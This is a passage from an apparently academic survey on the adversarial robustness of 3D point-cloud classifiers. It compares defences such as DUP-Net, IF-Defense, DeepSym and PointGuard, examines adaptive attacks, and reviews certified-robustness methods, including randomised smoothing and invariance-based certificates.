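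In *DUP-Net*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018) followed outlier removal with a trained network, PU-Net, that generates a denser cloud from the remaining points. They report that on PointNet, DUP-Net eliminated 83.8% of C&W attacks that shift points and 50.0% of those that add points, but only 9.0% of saliency attacks that delete 200 points. Adding points to the surviving surface does little to restore a missing lamp base.

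*IF-Defense* also starts with outlier removal, but then tries to reconstruct the surface. A network trained on clean objects estimates an implicit function, which indicates whether any given position in space lies inside the object. The surface is the boundary between inside and outside. The defence then moves the points to reduce two losses, one that pulls them towards this surface and one that pushes each point away from its nearest neighbours, so that they spread out evenly. Because the network has learned from complete objects, it can partly fill a hole with an estimate of the missing surface. This may be why the paper reports accuracy 20.02 percentage points higher than that of earlier defences against saliency deletion on PointNet.

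All four methods also alter clouds that nobody has attacked. Zhang and colleagues measured the cost for PointNet on ModelNet40.

| Cleaning method | Accuracy on unaltered clouds | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.49% | – |
| Statistical outlier removal | 87.80% | 0.69 |
| Simple random sampling | 87.24% | 1.25 |
| DUP-Net | 86.83% | 1.66 |
| IF-Defense | 84.20% | 4.29 |

PointNet is a favourable case for cleaning because it tolerates missing points well. Alonso, Li and Li (2026), in *Beyond Defenses*, found that outlier removal barely reduced PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40, but reduced DGCNN's by 2.7 percentage points there and by 4.1 on the real scans of ScanObjectNN.

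### Attacks that allow for the cleaning

Zhou's group had tested DUP-Net with attacks computed on PointNet alone. In *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) considered an attacker who knows about the defence. Gradients pass through PU-Net, which is differentiable, but not through outlier removal, because each point is either kept or removed. Sun and colleagues therefore treated the removal as a fixed mask within each step and used the gradients of the remaining points.

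The next table gives the accuracy after each attack. The PGD attacks were untargeted, took 200 steps and limited the change in each coordinate.

| Attack | PointNet alone | With PU-Net | Full DUP-Net | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 87.5% | 86.3% | 0 |
| C&W on PointNet alone | 0.0% | 23.9% | 84.5% | 0.77 |
| C&W on PointNet with PU-Net | 2.3% | 0.0% | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| C&W on full DUP-Net | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.62 |
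| PGD, limit 0.01 | 7.1% | 5.9% | 5.4% | – |
| PGD, limit 0.05 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.8% | – |

DUP-Net has 84.5% accuracy against the attack from the original evaluation, compared with 86.3% on clean clouds, but its accuracy drops to zero against the adaptive version of the attack.

The defence roughly doubled the mean L2 distance the targeted C&W attack needed, to 1.62, which is more than the roughly 1.1 produced by the random jitter in PointNet's training. Sun and colleagues judge from pictures that the altered clouds are still almost indistinguishable from the originals, but they did not test this with observers.

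The size of the change is clearer in the PGD results. With a limit of 0.01 per coordinate, the L2 distance of a cloud of 1,024 points cannot exceed 0.55, half that of the training jitter. Yet PointNet with DUP-Net kept only 5.4% accuracy, slightly less than without it. Outlier removal can do little here because no point moves more than 0.017, so no $d_i$ can change by more than 0.035, and distances between neighbours in a random sample already vary by nearly that much. Sun and colleagues add that PU-Net itself is sensitive to small shifts of all the points.

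They also broke a defence that discards suspicious features inside the network instead of points. GvG-PointNet++ predicts the object's centre from each local feature and ignores the feature if the prediction is too far off. The original evaluation used an attack aimed only at the classification, which left 5.4% accuracy when each coordinate could change by at most 0.05. Under the same limit, an attack aimed only at the predicted centres left 0.0%. This second attack probably worked by triggering the filter rather than evading it, so that the network ignored too many features to identify the object.

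The joint-gradient attack (JGBA), which Ma and colleagues published in 2020, specifically targets outlier removal. It combines gradients from the cloud before and after the filter, so that the perturbed cloud fools the classifier with or without the filter. In *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025), JGBA succeeded on 97.9% of ModelNet40 clouds despite outlier removal. The nine other attacks in the comparison succeeded on 89.2% to 98.0%, including SI-Adv at 96.4%.

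These rates are hard to reconcile with the benchmark by Ji and colleagues, where PointNet with outlier removal still classified 63.2% of SI-Adv's clouds correctly. The attackers in that benchmark worked on a different copy of PointNet and did not know about the filter, which probably explains part of the gap. The perturbation budgets may also differ.

### Why some small shifts must get through

The defended system cleans a cloud $X$ with a filter $g$ and then applies the classifier $f$, so it computes $f(g(X))$. When the filter leaves a cloud unchanged, $g(X)=X$ and the defended system gives the same answer as the undefended one. An attacker can look for adversarial examples among such clouds. If the filter changes the cloud, the attacker needs $f$ to misclassify $g(X)$.

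A perfect filter $g$ would turn every harmless variant of an object into the same cloud. This is possible for reorderings of the points but not for small shifts, because a long chain of small shifts can turn a chair into an airplane. If $g$ gave the same output before and after every small shift, it would give the same output for the chair and the airplane, and no classifier could tell them apart from that output.

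Any useful filter has to let some small shifts of points through. Random jitter will rarely produce the harmful ones, but an attacker who knows the filter can search for them. The filter also changes where the classifier's errors lie, so adversarial examples made against the unfiltered classifier often fail, and tests that use them make the filter look strong.

### Adversarial training and the choice of pooling

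Adversarial training trains the network on attacked clouds instead of cleaning the input, as ART-Point did with rotations. Sun and colleagues shifted points in the training clouds by at most 0.05 per coordinate. They used seven steps of PGD in training and 200 in testing, starting each attack from a random position within that limit.

They chose this budget by eye because they knew of no quantitative study of how much change people tolerate. It lets a point move up to 0.087, the same distance allowed by the cubes of side 0.05 that hardly affected people's accuracy in the experiment by Fu and colleagues. The budget is therefore reasonable for keeping the class recognizable, although nobody has asked people to name clouds with adversarial shifts of this size.

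Sun and colleagues' main finding concerns pooling, which combines the values from all points into one list regardless of the points' order. PointNet takes the maximum, but many other functions are also invariant to permutation. Sun and colleagues trained PointNet, without its alignment networks, with nine of these functions.

| Pooling in PointNet | Accuracy on clean clouds | Accuracy under PGD |
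|---|---|---|
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| Maximum | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Attention (three versions) | 73.5% to 75.1% | 22.1% to 25.4% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| FSPool (sorting) | 82.8% | 29.8% |
| SoftPool (sorting) | 79.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSym (sorting) | 82.7% | 33.6% |

Max pooling takes each pooled number from a single point, so in a cloud of 1,024 points the other 1,023 contribute nothing to what the network learns about that number. Sum pooling lets every point contribute, but gives them all the same weight, including those the attacker has moved. A few extreme values cannot move the median far, but during adversarial training, median pooling slows the attack so much that seven steps do not find the worst examples, and the network never learns to resist them.

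A network can sort each feature's values across all points in descending order and learn a weight for each rank. This gives it more freedom than taking the maximum or the sum, which are both special cases.

Sorting each feature separately also avoids the instability that Qi and colleagues found when they sorted whole rows. If no value changes by more than $\delta$, no entry in the sorted list changes by more than $\delta$. For example, if the values 0.50 and 0.49 become 0.49 and 0.50, the sorted list stays the same.

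DeepSym, which Sun and colleagues designed, passes the sorted values through a small network $m$:

$$g_j = m\big(\mathrm{sort}(F_{1j},\dots,F_{nj})\big).$$

Here $F_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ at point $i$, and all features share the same five-layer $m$. DeepSym first applies an additional linear map to the features because the preceding layer sets about half the values to zero and sorting many equal values is unstable.

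Training with stronger attacks helped DeepSym further. With 20 steps of PGD in training, PointNet with DeepSym kept 47.0% accuracy under the 200-step attack, compared with 18.5% for max pooling and 40.5% for SoftPool. The paper's abstract reports the 28.5-point gain over max pooling. The gains on two other networks were smaller. With seven-step training, DeepSym beat the default pooling by 5.1 points on DeepSets and 6.1 on DSS.

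There is no sign that the improvement comes from obfuscated gradients. If it did, one would expect black-box attacks to do better than attacks that use DeepSym's gradients, but they did much worse. Three black-box attacks with 2,000 tries per cloud left DeepSym with 72.1% to 73.1% accuracy. DeepSym also has no separate cleaning step, so an ordinary white-box attack is already adaptive. For most of the pooling functions, accuracy stopped falling after about 200 attack steps, though with the median it was still falling after 1,000.

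A network that misclassifies 53% of attacked clouds is still far from safe, and the result covers only shifts of up to 0.05 per coordinate, not deletions, added points or rotations. Sun and colleagues found that adversarial training worked better once they removed random rotations from the training data, which fits the evidence of a trade-off between robustness to small changes and robustness to rotation. They left out networks such as PointNet++ and DGCNN, arguing that the search for nearest neighbours is not differentiable and makes adversarial training ineffective.

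### Combining the defences

Ji and colleagues extended adversarial training to several kinds of attack. Their hybrid training divides the objects of each class into equal parts and attacks each part differently, by adding 200 points, deleting 300 or shifting points with PGD. They then combined this training with outlier removal and the surface reconstruction used in IF-Defense.

The benchmark covers eight networks and eleven attacks. The attackers could add 100 points, delete 200, or shift every coordinate by up to 0.16.

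| Defence | No attack | PGD | SI-Adv | 200 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.64% | 34.32% | 31.40% | 59.64% |
| Outlier removal | 86.95% | 42.10% | 63.21% | 57.86% |
| IF-Defense | 85.33% | 44.89% | 68.60% | 65.19% |
| Hybrid training | 88.57% | 80.15% | 53.08% | 77.55% |
| All combined | 87.36% | 76.70% | 76.26% | 80.79% |

Outlier removal slightly lowered accuracy under deletion attacks, as expected, since it deletes more points. Hybrid training worked very well against PGD and deletion, which were used in training, but less well against SI-Adv, which was not. Combining the two methods compensates for these weaknesses, giving an average accuracy of 83.45% over all networks and attacks, compared with 67.06% without any defence.

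The averages are uncertain because some of the published results may be in the wrong rows. For four of the eight networks, the accuracies of hybrid training and IF-Defense are identical to two decimal places on two of the attacks and close on most others. Hybrid training's accuracy against PGD is 39% to 54% on these four networks, compared with 77% to 81% on the other four.

More importantly, none of the attacks was adaptive. Ji and colleagues made every adversarial example on a substitute PointNet and assumed the attacker knew nothing about the defence. They argue that this is more realistic because attackers can rarely inspect a deployed system. The benchmark therefore measures how well defences handle examples made for a different network, many of which even undefended networks classify correctly. Judging by what happened to DUP-Net, the outlier removal and reconstruction steps would probably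 help much less against an attacker who knew about them. Hybrid training might keep more of its effect because it changes the classifier itself.

### Filtering by frequency

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PWAVEP*, try to remove only the part of a cloud that an attacker is likely to have changed. They connect each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and treat the coordinates as signals on the resulting graph. A signal $h$ is smooth if

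$$h^{\top}Lh = \sum_{(i,j)}(h_i-h_j)^2$$

is small, where the sum runs over connected pairs and $L$ is the graph's Laplacian matrix. High-frequency signals change sharply from one neighbour to the next. Take the sphere with points about 0.11 apart. If two neighbours move 0.05 in opposite directions, the squared difference between their shifts is about 0.01. If the whole sphere grows by 0.05, it is only about 0.00003.

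Li and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed will use high frequencies, because for a given total amount of movement these change the earth mover's distance least. This distance is how far the points of one cloud have to travel, on average, to form the other. It probably doesn't reflect what people see very well. By this reasoning, a rough sphere would be harder to notice than a slightly larger smooth one, whereas Wen and colleagues designed GeoA3 to avoid such roughness.

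PWAVEP gives each point two scores. The first uses wavelets, which separate a signal by both frequency and location, to measure how strongly the classifier's loss responds to high-frequency detail around the point. The second measures how unusual the point's distance to its neighbours is. The method deletes the 1% of points with the highest combined scores. It keeps the next 9% but sets the most influential high-frequency component of each to zero. In a cloud of 1,024 points, the two steps affect about 100.

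On PointNet, PWAVEP raised accuracy on ModelNet40 clouds perturbed by SI-Adv from 0% to 75.5%, compared with 63.1% for outlier removal and 68.4% for a simple filter that removes all high frequencies. Accuracy on clean clouds fell by about one percentage point. On three of the four networks, accuracy on ModelNet40 was lowest against HiT-ADV, which makes sense because HiT-ADV bends the surface smoothly and so relies less on high frequencies.

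Li and colleagues describe their attackers as white-box, but these attackers know only the classifier, not the filter. The paper reports no adaptive attack. An obvious one would restrict the shifts to low frequencies, where PWAVEP barely intervenes. The method's operations are all smooth except for ranking the points and choosing neighbours, so an evaluator could also build an adaptive attack by treating both choices as fixed within each step, as Sun and colleagues did with outlier removal.

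### Training the network to ignore small changes

In May 2026, Alonso and colleagues proposed manifold-aligned regularisation (MAPR), which needs neither a filter nor adversarial examples. During training, it makes a second copy $X'$ of each cloud with a small random rotation and some jitter, and adds a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE} + \lambda\,\frac{D(p,p')}{\|\Phi(X)-\Phi(X')\|^2+\epsilon}.$$

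CE is the usual classification loss, $D$ measures how much the predicted class probabilities differ between the two copies, and $\Phi$ is a set of 17 numbers per point that describe the local geometry. The network also receives these numbers as input. The penalty is largest when the prediction changes but the geometry hardly does. This is similar to the stability condition in *Geometric Deep Learning*.

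The theory requires the 17 geometric numbers to stay nearly the same under rigid motions, but 12 of them are local averages of the coordinates, which rotate with the object. A rotation therefore increases the denominator and weakens the penalty for a changed prediction. Four others are meant to describe density, but the paper defines them as the product of a matrix whose rows each sum to one and a list of ones, so they always equal one, whatever the density.

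MAPR nevertheless raised accuracy by an average of 20.02 percentage points on ModelNet40 and 8.83 on ScanObjectNN, across eight attacks and five networks. On ModelNet40, PointNet's accuracy rose from 37.9% to 53.1%, compared with 44.2% under adversarial training. Without the geometric inputs, the extra loss term gained about 6.8 points on ModelNet40, so learning to ignore small random changes accounts for less than half of the improvement.

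The comparison with adversarial training is weaker than it looks. Alonso and colleagues trained against shifts with an L2 limit of 0.05. If this limit applies to the whole cloud, it is a sixth of the average distance that Xiang and colleagues needed to fool PointNet, so the training attacks were very mild.

In the same tests, adding outlier removal to the ordinary networks raised their average accuracy by 20.6 points on ModelNet40, slightly more than MAPR did, and by 13.1 points on ScanObjectNN. Yet Sun and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a defence built on outlier removal to zero. A gain of 20 points in such tests is therefore little evidence that a defence would withstand an attacker who knows about it.

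Alonso and colleagues used white-box attacks on the trained networks but report none designed around MAPR. They also don't say whether the attackers' gradients pass through the geometric inputs, which change whenever a point moves. An attack that ignored this dependence would use the wrong gradient. The results for DGCNN and PointMLP hint at such a problem. Before MAPR was added, PGD on the network itself did more damage than a transfer attack, which uses gradients from other networks, but with MAPR the order reversed. The two attacks may have had different budgets, but that alone would not explain the reversal. Repeating PGD with gradients through all 17 numbers, and with 200 steps instead of 20, would show how much of the gain is real.

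## Robustness definitions and guarantees that use invariance

An experiment can show that a defence withstands certain attacks, but a later attack may still break it, as happened to DUP-Net. A certificate is a proof that a prediction stays the same for every input in a given region, so no attack, existing or future, can succeed there.

The region is usually a ball, meaning all inputs within some distance of the original, but ordinary distances suit point clouds poorly. A quarter-turn moves a thin rod of 1,024 points an L2 distance of about 26, and a ball with that radius would also include many other objects.

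### Distance after the best alignment

Schuchardt and colleagues therefore start by changing the distance. Let $d$ be an ordinary distance, such as L2, and let $G$ be the group of transformations that preserve the meaning of the input. The new distance is

$$\hat d(x,x') = \min_{g\in G} d(x,\, g\cdot x').$$

The distance up to $G$ is the distance that remains after moving the altered input as close to the original as $G$ allows. If $G$ contains the rigid motions, the distance between the rod and its turned copy falls from 26 to 0. If the rod is bent as well as turned, this distance measures only the bend.

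They derive this formula from three requirements. Under the new distance, all transformed versions of $x'$ should be equally far from $x$. Two inputs that are close under $d$ should stay close, so the new distance may never exceed $d$. Within these limits, the new distance should be as large as possible, which rules out trivial choices such as setting every distance to zero. If the transformations in $G$ preserve $d$, as permutations and rigid motions preserve L2, this formula is the only one that meets all three requirements.

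Outputs need similar care, because in some tasks they should change with the input. A network that predicts the force on each atom of a molecule should return rotated forces when the molecule rotates. Comparing the two outputs directly would count this correct behaviour as an error. Schuchardt and colleagues undo the transformation on the output before comparing, and call a prediction robust if

$$\max_{g\in G}\;\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\; d_{\text{out}}\big(f(x),\; g^{-1}\cdot f(g\cdot x')\big)\le\delta.$$

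An attacker makes a small change to $x$, giving $x'$, and then applies any transformation $g$. Undoing $g$ on the network's prediction for $g\cdot x'$ should give a result within $\delta$ of its prediction for $x$. In classification, the transformations don't change the labels and $\delta$ is 0, so the condition becomes $f(g\cdot x')=f(x)$.

With $\varepsilon=0$, the condition covers only the transformations in $G$. If $G$ contains all rotations, most of the networks' predictions in the tests by Zhao and colleagues fail even this weakest version.

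### Why matching symmetries help

Checking the condition directly would require searching over every transformation as well as every small change. Computing the aligned distance can also be very hard, because the best rotation and the best correspondence between points depend on each other.

A network with the same symmetries as the task makes this search unnecessary. If $f$ is equivariant, then

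$$g^{-1}\cdot f(g\cdot x') = g^{-1}\cdot g\cdot f(x') = f(x').$$

The transformation cancels, leaving the ordinary condition that $f(x')$ stay close to $f(x)$ whenever $d(x,x')\le\varepsilon$. Any proof of ordinary robustness for such a network therefore also proves robustness under the new definition, and nobody has to compute an alignment.

3DVerifier, a certification program for PointNet, proves robustness to L2 changes of 0.959 on average. Since neither the task nor PointNet depends on the order of the points, the same figure holds when the distance is measured after the best matching of points. However, Xiang and colleagues fooled a PointNet on every object they tried with shifts averaging 0.30, so the networks or clouds behind the two figures must differ.

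The cancellation requires exact invariance. Versions of PointNet++ whose first centre depends on the row order aren't exactly invariant to permutations. RIConv++'s accuracy varied slightly with rotation in the benchmark by Chowdhury and colleagues, so its implementation may not be exactly invariant to rotations either.

### Randomised smoothing

3DVerifier cannot handle DGCNN or other architectures, and Schuchardt and colleagues knew of no certification method designed for rotation-equivariant networks. They use randomised smoothing, which needs no access to a network's internals. It takes any base classifier $b$, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate, and returns the class that $b$ predicts most often:

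$$f(X) = \arg\max_y\; \Pr\big[\,b(X+\text{noise})=y\,\big].$$

The certificate is for the smoothed classifier $f$, not for $b$. Let $p$ be the probability of the winning class. If an attacker changes $X$ by $\Delta$, that probability is still at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\Delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. To see why, imagine the worst possible classifier. It predicts the winning class on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\Delta$, so the attacker moves straight towards the boundary. For the winning class to have probability $p$, the boundary must be $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away. As long as the attacker hasn't reached it, the class keeps more than half of the probability. The certified radius is therefore

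$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma=0.1$ and $p=0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 1.28 and $r$ is about 0.128. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) stresses that the bound depends on $p$ alone, so it applies to any classifier without modification.

This formula gives nothing when $p$ is below one half. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and model security, gives a version that also uses the probability $q$ of the runner-up:

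$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(q)\big).$$

For $p=0.45$, $q=0.10$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the radius is about 0.058.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender classifies many noisy copies and uses a lower confidence bound on $p$. The certificate holds only with high probability. Schuchardt and Günnemann used 10,000 samples per bound and 99.9% confidence. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same label, the bound on $p$ is about 0.9993, so the radius cannot exceed about $3.2\sigma$.

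More noise therefore allows larger radii but reduces accuracy. On ModelNet40, Schuchardt and colleagues smoothed ordinary PointNet and DGCNN networks and certified their predictions using the distance between point clouds after the best matching of their points.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy of smoothed PointNet | Accuracy of smoothed DGCNN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88% | 90.4% |
| 0.25 | 75.5% | 79.9% |

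These accuracies are for unaltered clouds, which is the same as certified accuracy at distance zero. At $\sigma=0.25$, DGCNN's certified accuracy was up to 6.3 percentage points above PointNet's. The largest distance they could certify with any of their noise levels was about 0.8, which is more than twice the average shift in the attack by Xiang and colleagues but less than the random jitter in PointNet's training.

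The same group also certified force predictions for molecules, where the outputs have to rotate with the inputs. For input changes of up to 2 femtometres, the average bound on the change in the forces was 2 to 13 times smaller than the networks' ordinary errors. But an atom is roughly an ångström across, which is 50,000 times larger than 2 femtometres. The group presents these results mainly as protection against measurement errors, not attackers.

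### Moving a cloud into the certified ball

A year earlier, Schuchardt and Günnemann had used invariance to enlarge the certified region. If $f$ gives one label to everything in a ball and is constant on each orbit, it gives that label to every orbit that passes through the ball. An altered cloud therefore gets the same label if some permitted transformation moves it into the ball.

This argument requires the smoothed classifier to be invariant, but a designer only controls the base classifier. Gaussian noise preserves the invariance because its distribution is the same in every direction and for every point. Rotating a cloud and then adding noise gives the same distribution as adding noise and then rotating. The same holds for translations, reflections and permutations.

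Take the radius of 0.128 and a cloud of 1,024 points. Shifting every point by 0.01 in the same direction has an L2 norm of $0.01\times\sqrt{1024}=0.32$, well outside the ball. If the classifier is invariant to translation, we can subtract the average shift $\overline\Delta$ from every point's shift, and the condition becomes

$$\|\Delta-\mathbf 1\,\overline\Delta\| < r,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones that repeats the average for each point. Subtracting the average leaves nothing in this case, so the certificate covers the shifted cloud.

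| Change to the cloud | L2 norm | Norm without the average shift | Inside the radius of 0.128? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All points shift by 0.01 in the same direction | 0.32 | 0 | only without the average shift |
| Jitter with an average of zero | 0.10 | 0.10 | yes |
| Both of these together | 0.335 | 0.10 | only without the average shift |
| Half the points shift by 0.01, half by 0.01 the opposite way | 0.32 | 0.32 | no |

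The last row changes the shape, and translation invariance doesn't help with it.

For rotations, the certificate requires $\|X'R^{\top}-X\|<r$, where $R$ is the rotation that best aligns the two clouds. A standard matrix decomposition of $X^{\top}X'$ gives $R$ directly. For permutations, the corresponding step is to find the best matching between the rows of $X$ and $X'$.

The certified region contains all clouds within $r$ of the original after alignment, so it is a ball under the distance that the 2023 paper later justified. It includes infinitely many clouds outside the ordinary ball because an object can be moved arbitrarily far away. These additional clouds are all moved or reordered copies of clouds already in the ordinary ball, so the certificate protects against no more bending of the object than the ordinary ball does.

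The argument doesn't depend on smoothing. Any certified region can be enlarged in this way, provided the classifier is exactly invariant.

### Tight certificates

The radius $r$ holds even for the worst classifier that gives the winning class probability $p$. That classifier has a flat boundary and usually has no invariances. If the defender knows that the real classifier is invariant, they can rule out many of the worst cases and may be able to prove a stronger guarantee. Schuchardt and Günnemann call a certificate tight if it is the best possible given only $p$ and the invariance.

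For translations, the tight certificate equals the orbit-based one, so subtracting the average shift gives the best possible certificate. For rotations, the tight certificate is strictly stronger than the orbit-based one for every altered cloud that isn't a rotated copy of the original.

To derive it, they look for the worst classifier among the rotation-invariant ones. This classifier measures how well a noisy cloud $Z$ matches the original cloud $X$, averaged over all rotations:

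$$\beta_X(Z) = \int_{SO(3)} \exp\!\big(\langle ZR^{\top},X\rangle/\sigma^2\big)\,dR.$$

The brackets denote the sum of products of corresponding coordinates. The classifier assigns $Z$ to the winning class if $\beta_{X'}(Z)/\beta_X(Z)$ is at most some threshold, that is, if $Z$ doesn't match the altered cloud $X'$ too much better than it matches $X$. The threshold is chosen to give the winning class probability $p$ around $X$. If the winning class still has probability above one half around $X'$, the certificate covers $X'$.

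The integral has a closed formula in two dimensions but requires numerical approximation in three. In both cases, the final probabilities come from sampling. The paper gives only orbit-based certificates for permutations and reflections, not tight ones.

The gain can be large in theory. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p=0.8$ and a two-dimensional cloud whose coordinates have a total L2 norm of 0.01, the orbit-based certificate covers enlarging the cloud by up to about 0.4, and the tight certificate covers up to 0.73. But the noise level $\sigma$ in this example is fifty times the cloud's norm.

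The advantage shrinks as the cloud becomes large compared with the noise. In ModelNet40, the average norm is 19.17, and the smoothed rotation-invariant networks kept at least 50% accuracy only with $\sigma$ up to about 0.25, which makes the cloud over 75 times as large as the noise. The advantage may shrink because the curved orbit of a rotated cloud looks almost straight at the scale of such small noise. Rotations then behave like translations, for which the two certificates coincide.

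### The experiments on point clouds

To get rotation-invariant classifiers, Schuchardt and Günnemann used PCA to find each cloud's main axes, fed the cloud to PointNet or DGCNN in every pose these axes allow, and averaged the scores. A third network used attention to combine the poses. The averaging networks normally use eight poses, one for each choice of the axes' directions. Half of these are mirror images, so the averaging networks ignore reflections too, which may not suit every task.

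They then added random shifts with a total norm of 0.1 to ModelNet40 clouds and rotated them by up to 10 degrees about a random axis. With $\sigma=0.1$, the ordinary smoothing certificate covered almost none of the altered clouds once the angle reached 2 degrees. This is expected, because a 2-degree rotation changes an average cloud by up to 0.67, while the certified radius can't exceed about 0.32. The share covered by the invariance-aware certificates hardly changed with the angle.

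In this experiment, the orbit-based certificate could guarantee every altered cloud that the tight certificate could, so the tight certificate brought no practical benefit. The result was similar for other noise levels and for clouds made from the handwritten digits of MNIST. On MNIST, adding translation invariance helped more. With $\sigma=0.2$, certificates that used only rotation invariance covered enlargements up to about 0.62, while those that used both still covered some at 0.8. This is probably because enlarging an off-centre digit also shifts it.

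For ordinary objects and moderate noise, the orbit-based certificate is therefore the sensible choice, since it is simpler and almost as strong.

### Proving stability over a range of angles

Three other methods, 3DCertify, 3DeformRS and TPC, try to prove that a network's prediction stays the same over a chosen range of transformations, such as all rotations of up to 20 degrees. They don't assume that the network is invariant.

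3DCertify (Lorenz and colleagues) computes a region that contains every cloud the transformation can produce, and tracks this region through the network layer by layer. The region also includes some clouds the transformation can't produce, so the method can fail to certify a prediction that is stable. 3DeformRS (Pérez and colleagues) and TPC use randomised smoothing, but they randomise the parameters of the transformation, such as the angle, instead of adding noise only to the points.

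In *TPC* (2022), Chu, Li and Li compared their method with DeepG3D, a baseline from the 3DCertify work. The table gives certified accuracy for rotations about the z axis.

| Largest angle | TPC | DeepG3D |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 84.2% | 81.8% |
| 60° | 83.8% | 81.0% |
| 180° | 81.3% | could not scale to this range |

TPC's certified accuracy also increased with the number of points, whereas DeepG3D's decreased because its approximation became looser.

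TPC's result for 180 degrees covers every turn about one axis but not tilting. A network with exact built-in invariance needs no such proof, because its accuracy under rotation equals its ordinary accuracy. These figures cover rotation alone, while an orbit-based certificate covers any rotation combined with any sufficiently small shift of the points.

A certificate for a limited range of rotations fits the task better than full invariance when an object keeps its class under a slight tilt but not upside down. Exact invariance cannot be limited to rotations of up to 20 degrees. These rotations do not form a group, since two of them can combine into a rotation of 40 degrees, so a network that is exactly invariant to them is also invariant to much larger rotations.

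### PointGuard and counting points

None of the certificates above covers added or deleted points, because L2 distance and Gaussian noise need a fixed number of rows. *PointGuard* instead measures perturbation size by the number of altered points. It draws many random subsets of $k$ points, classifies each one, and takes a majority vote. If an attacker alters only a few points, most of the small subsets contain none of them.

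Liu and colleagues used clouds of $n=2{,}048$ points and subsets of only $k=16$. If the attacker modifies $r$ points, the guarantee holds when

$$1-\binom{n-r}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} \;<\; \frac{p-q}{2},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the shares of the vote for the winner and the runner-up. The left side is the share of subsets that contain at least one modified point. For $r=30$ it is about 21%. In the worst case, all of these votes move from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by twice that share, so the winner needs a lead of more than 42 percentage points. For deletions, half that lead is enough.

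On ModelNet40, PointGuard had a certified accuracy of 69.7% against any modification of 30 points. An existing attack reduced the accuracy of an undefended PointNet to 0% in the same setting. The next table compares PointGuard's guarantees against deletion with the accuracy that DUP-Net kept under one deletion attack.

| Points deleted | PointGuard, certified | DUP-Net, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73.4% | 76.1% |
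| 100 | 64.3% | 67.7% |
| 150 | 53.5% | 57.7% |

PointGuard's figures are lower bounds that hold against any attack, apart from a small chance of sampling error, whereas a better attack could lower DUP-Net's figures. The guarantee seems worth the loss of about four percentage points.

Liu and colleagues also report that PointGuard beats ordinary randomised smoothing, which had 0% certified accuracy for 30 modified points. This follows from measuring perturbations by the number of modified points, each of which can move anywhere in a cube, by up to $2\sqrt3\approx3.46$. With their noise level of 0.5 and 10,000 samples, the smoothing radius cannot exceed about 1.6, so smoothing could not certify even one such point. PointGuard, however, loses its guarantee under jitter, however small the shifts are, because jitter affects every subset.

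The orbit argument should also apply to PointGuard. Rotating a cloud rotates each of its random subsets, so the votes would not change if the base network were rotation-invariant. The guarantee would then cover an attack that modifies 30 points and then applies any rotation.

### A frequency-based certificate from 2025

*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) presents FreqCert, which is meant to make voting work against small shifts of all the points. FreqCert connects neighbouring points in a graph and finds the graph frequency at which each point responds most strongly. It then draws 32 overlapping subsets of 128 points, each from a different frequency band, and takes a majority vote. A small shift should change the dominant frequency of only a few points, and so affect only a few subsets.

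The reported certified accuracy on ModelNet40 stays above zero for L2 changes up to 0.12, compared with 0.02 for randomised smoothing. There are reasons to doubt both figures.

FreqCert's radius of 0.12 is not a guarantee without further assumptions about the classifier. The formula for the radius depends on the frequencies and on how close each point is to changing bands, but not on the classifier, so it would give the same radius for a classifier whose output changes whenever any point moves. The argument counts the points that switch subsets, but a shift also changes the coordinates of the points that stay, and the network receives those coordinates. The formula also allows 15 of the 32 subsets to change their vote, which is safe only if all or nearly all of them voted correctly initially.

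The smoothing baseline looks unusually weak. At Zhou and colleagues' noise level of 0.5, a radius of 0.02 requires a probability of only 51.6% for the winning class, so their base network must have failed on nearly all the noisy clouds. Liu and colleagues used the same noise level, and their accuracy without attack was similar to PointGuard's, so the difference may lie in whether the network was trained on noisy clouds. Zhou and colleagues argue instead that small shifts invalidate smoothing's guarantee by disrupting the neighbourhoods of points. Such disruption can lower $p$, but the guarantee holds for any classifier, including one that depends on neighbourhoods.

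### What the proofs take for granted

All these proofs concern only the classifier's output and give no evidence that the true class stays the same throughout the certified region. Schuchardt and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees require knowing the task's symmetries in advance. They also note that the 2022 paper never discussed whether a constant prediction over the enlarged region is desirable.

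That paper's rotation certificates for MNIST cover every angle, so if the network correctly labels a 6, they can guarantee that it also labels the upside-down digit a 6, though people read it as a 9.

For point clouds, the assumption is probably safer for the ball than for the orbit. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.8, spread evenly over 1,024 points, moves each point by 0.025, which is unlikely to turn one object into another. If the attacker applies the whole perturbation to one point, that point strays but the rest of the object stays intact. The radius does not limit the size of the rotations in the orbit, so if some rotation does change the class, the certificate includes it at any radius.

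PointGuard's assumption is more doubtful, because a guarantee against 150 deletions also covers removing the whole base of a lamp.

Evidence about the true class has to come from people or from knowledge of the objects. For rotations, an experimenter could show people clouds from all 40 classes in random orientations and record which classes they confuse more often than when the objects are upright. If only tilting causes the extra confusion, the orbit-based certificate would still apply to rotations about the vertical axis, because these form a group of their own.

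## Adversarial objects that must survive scanning

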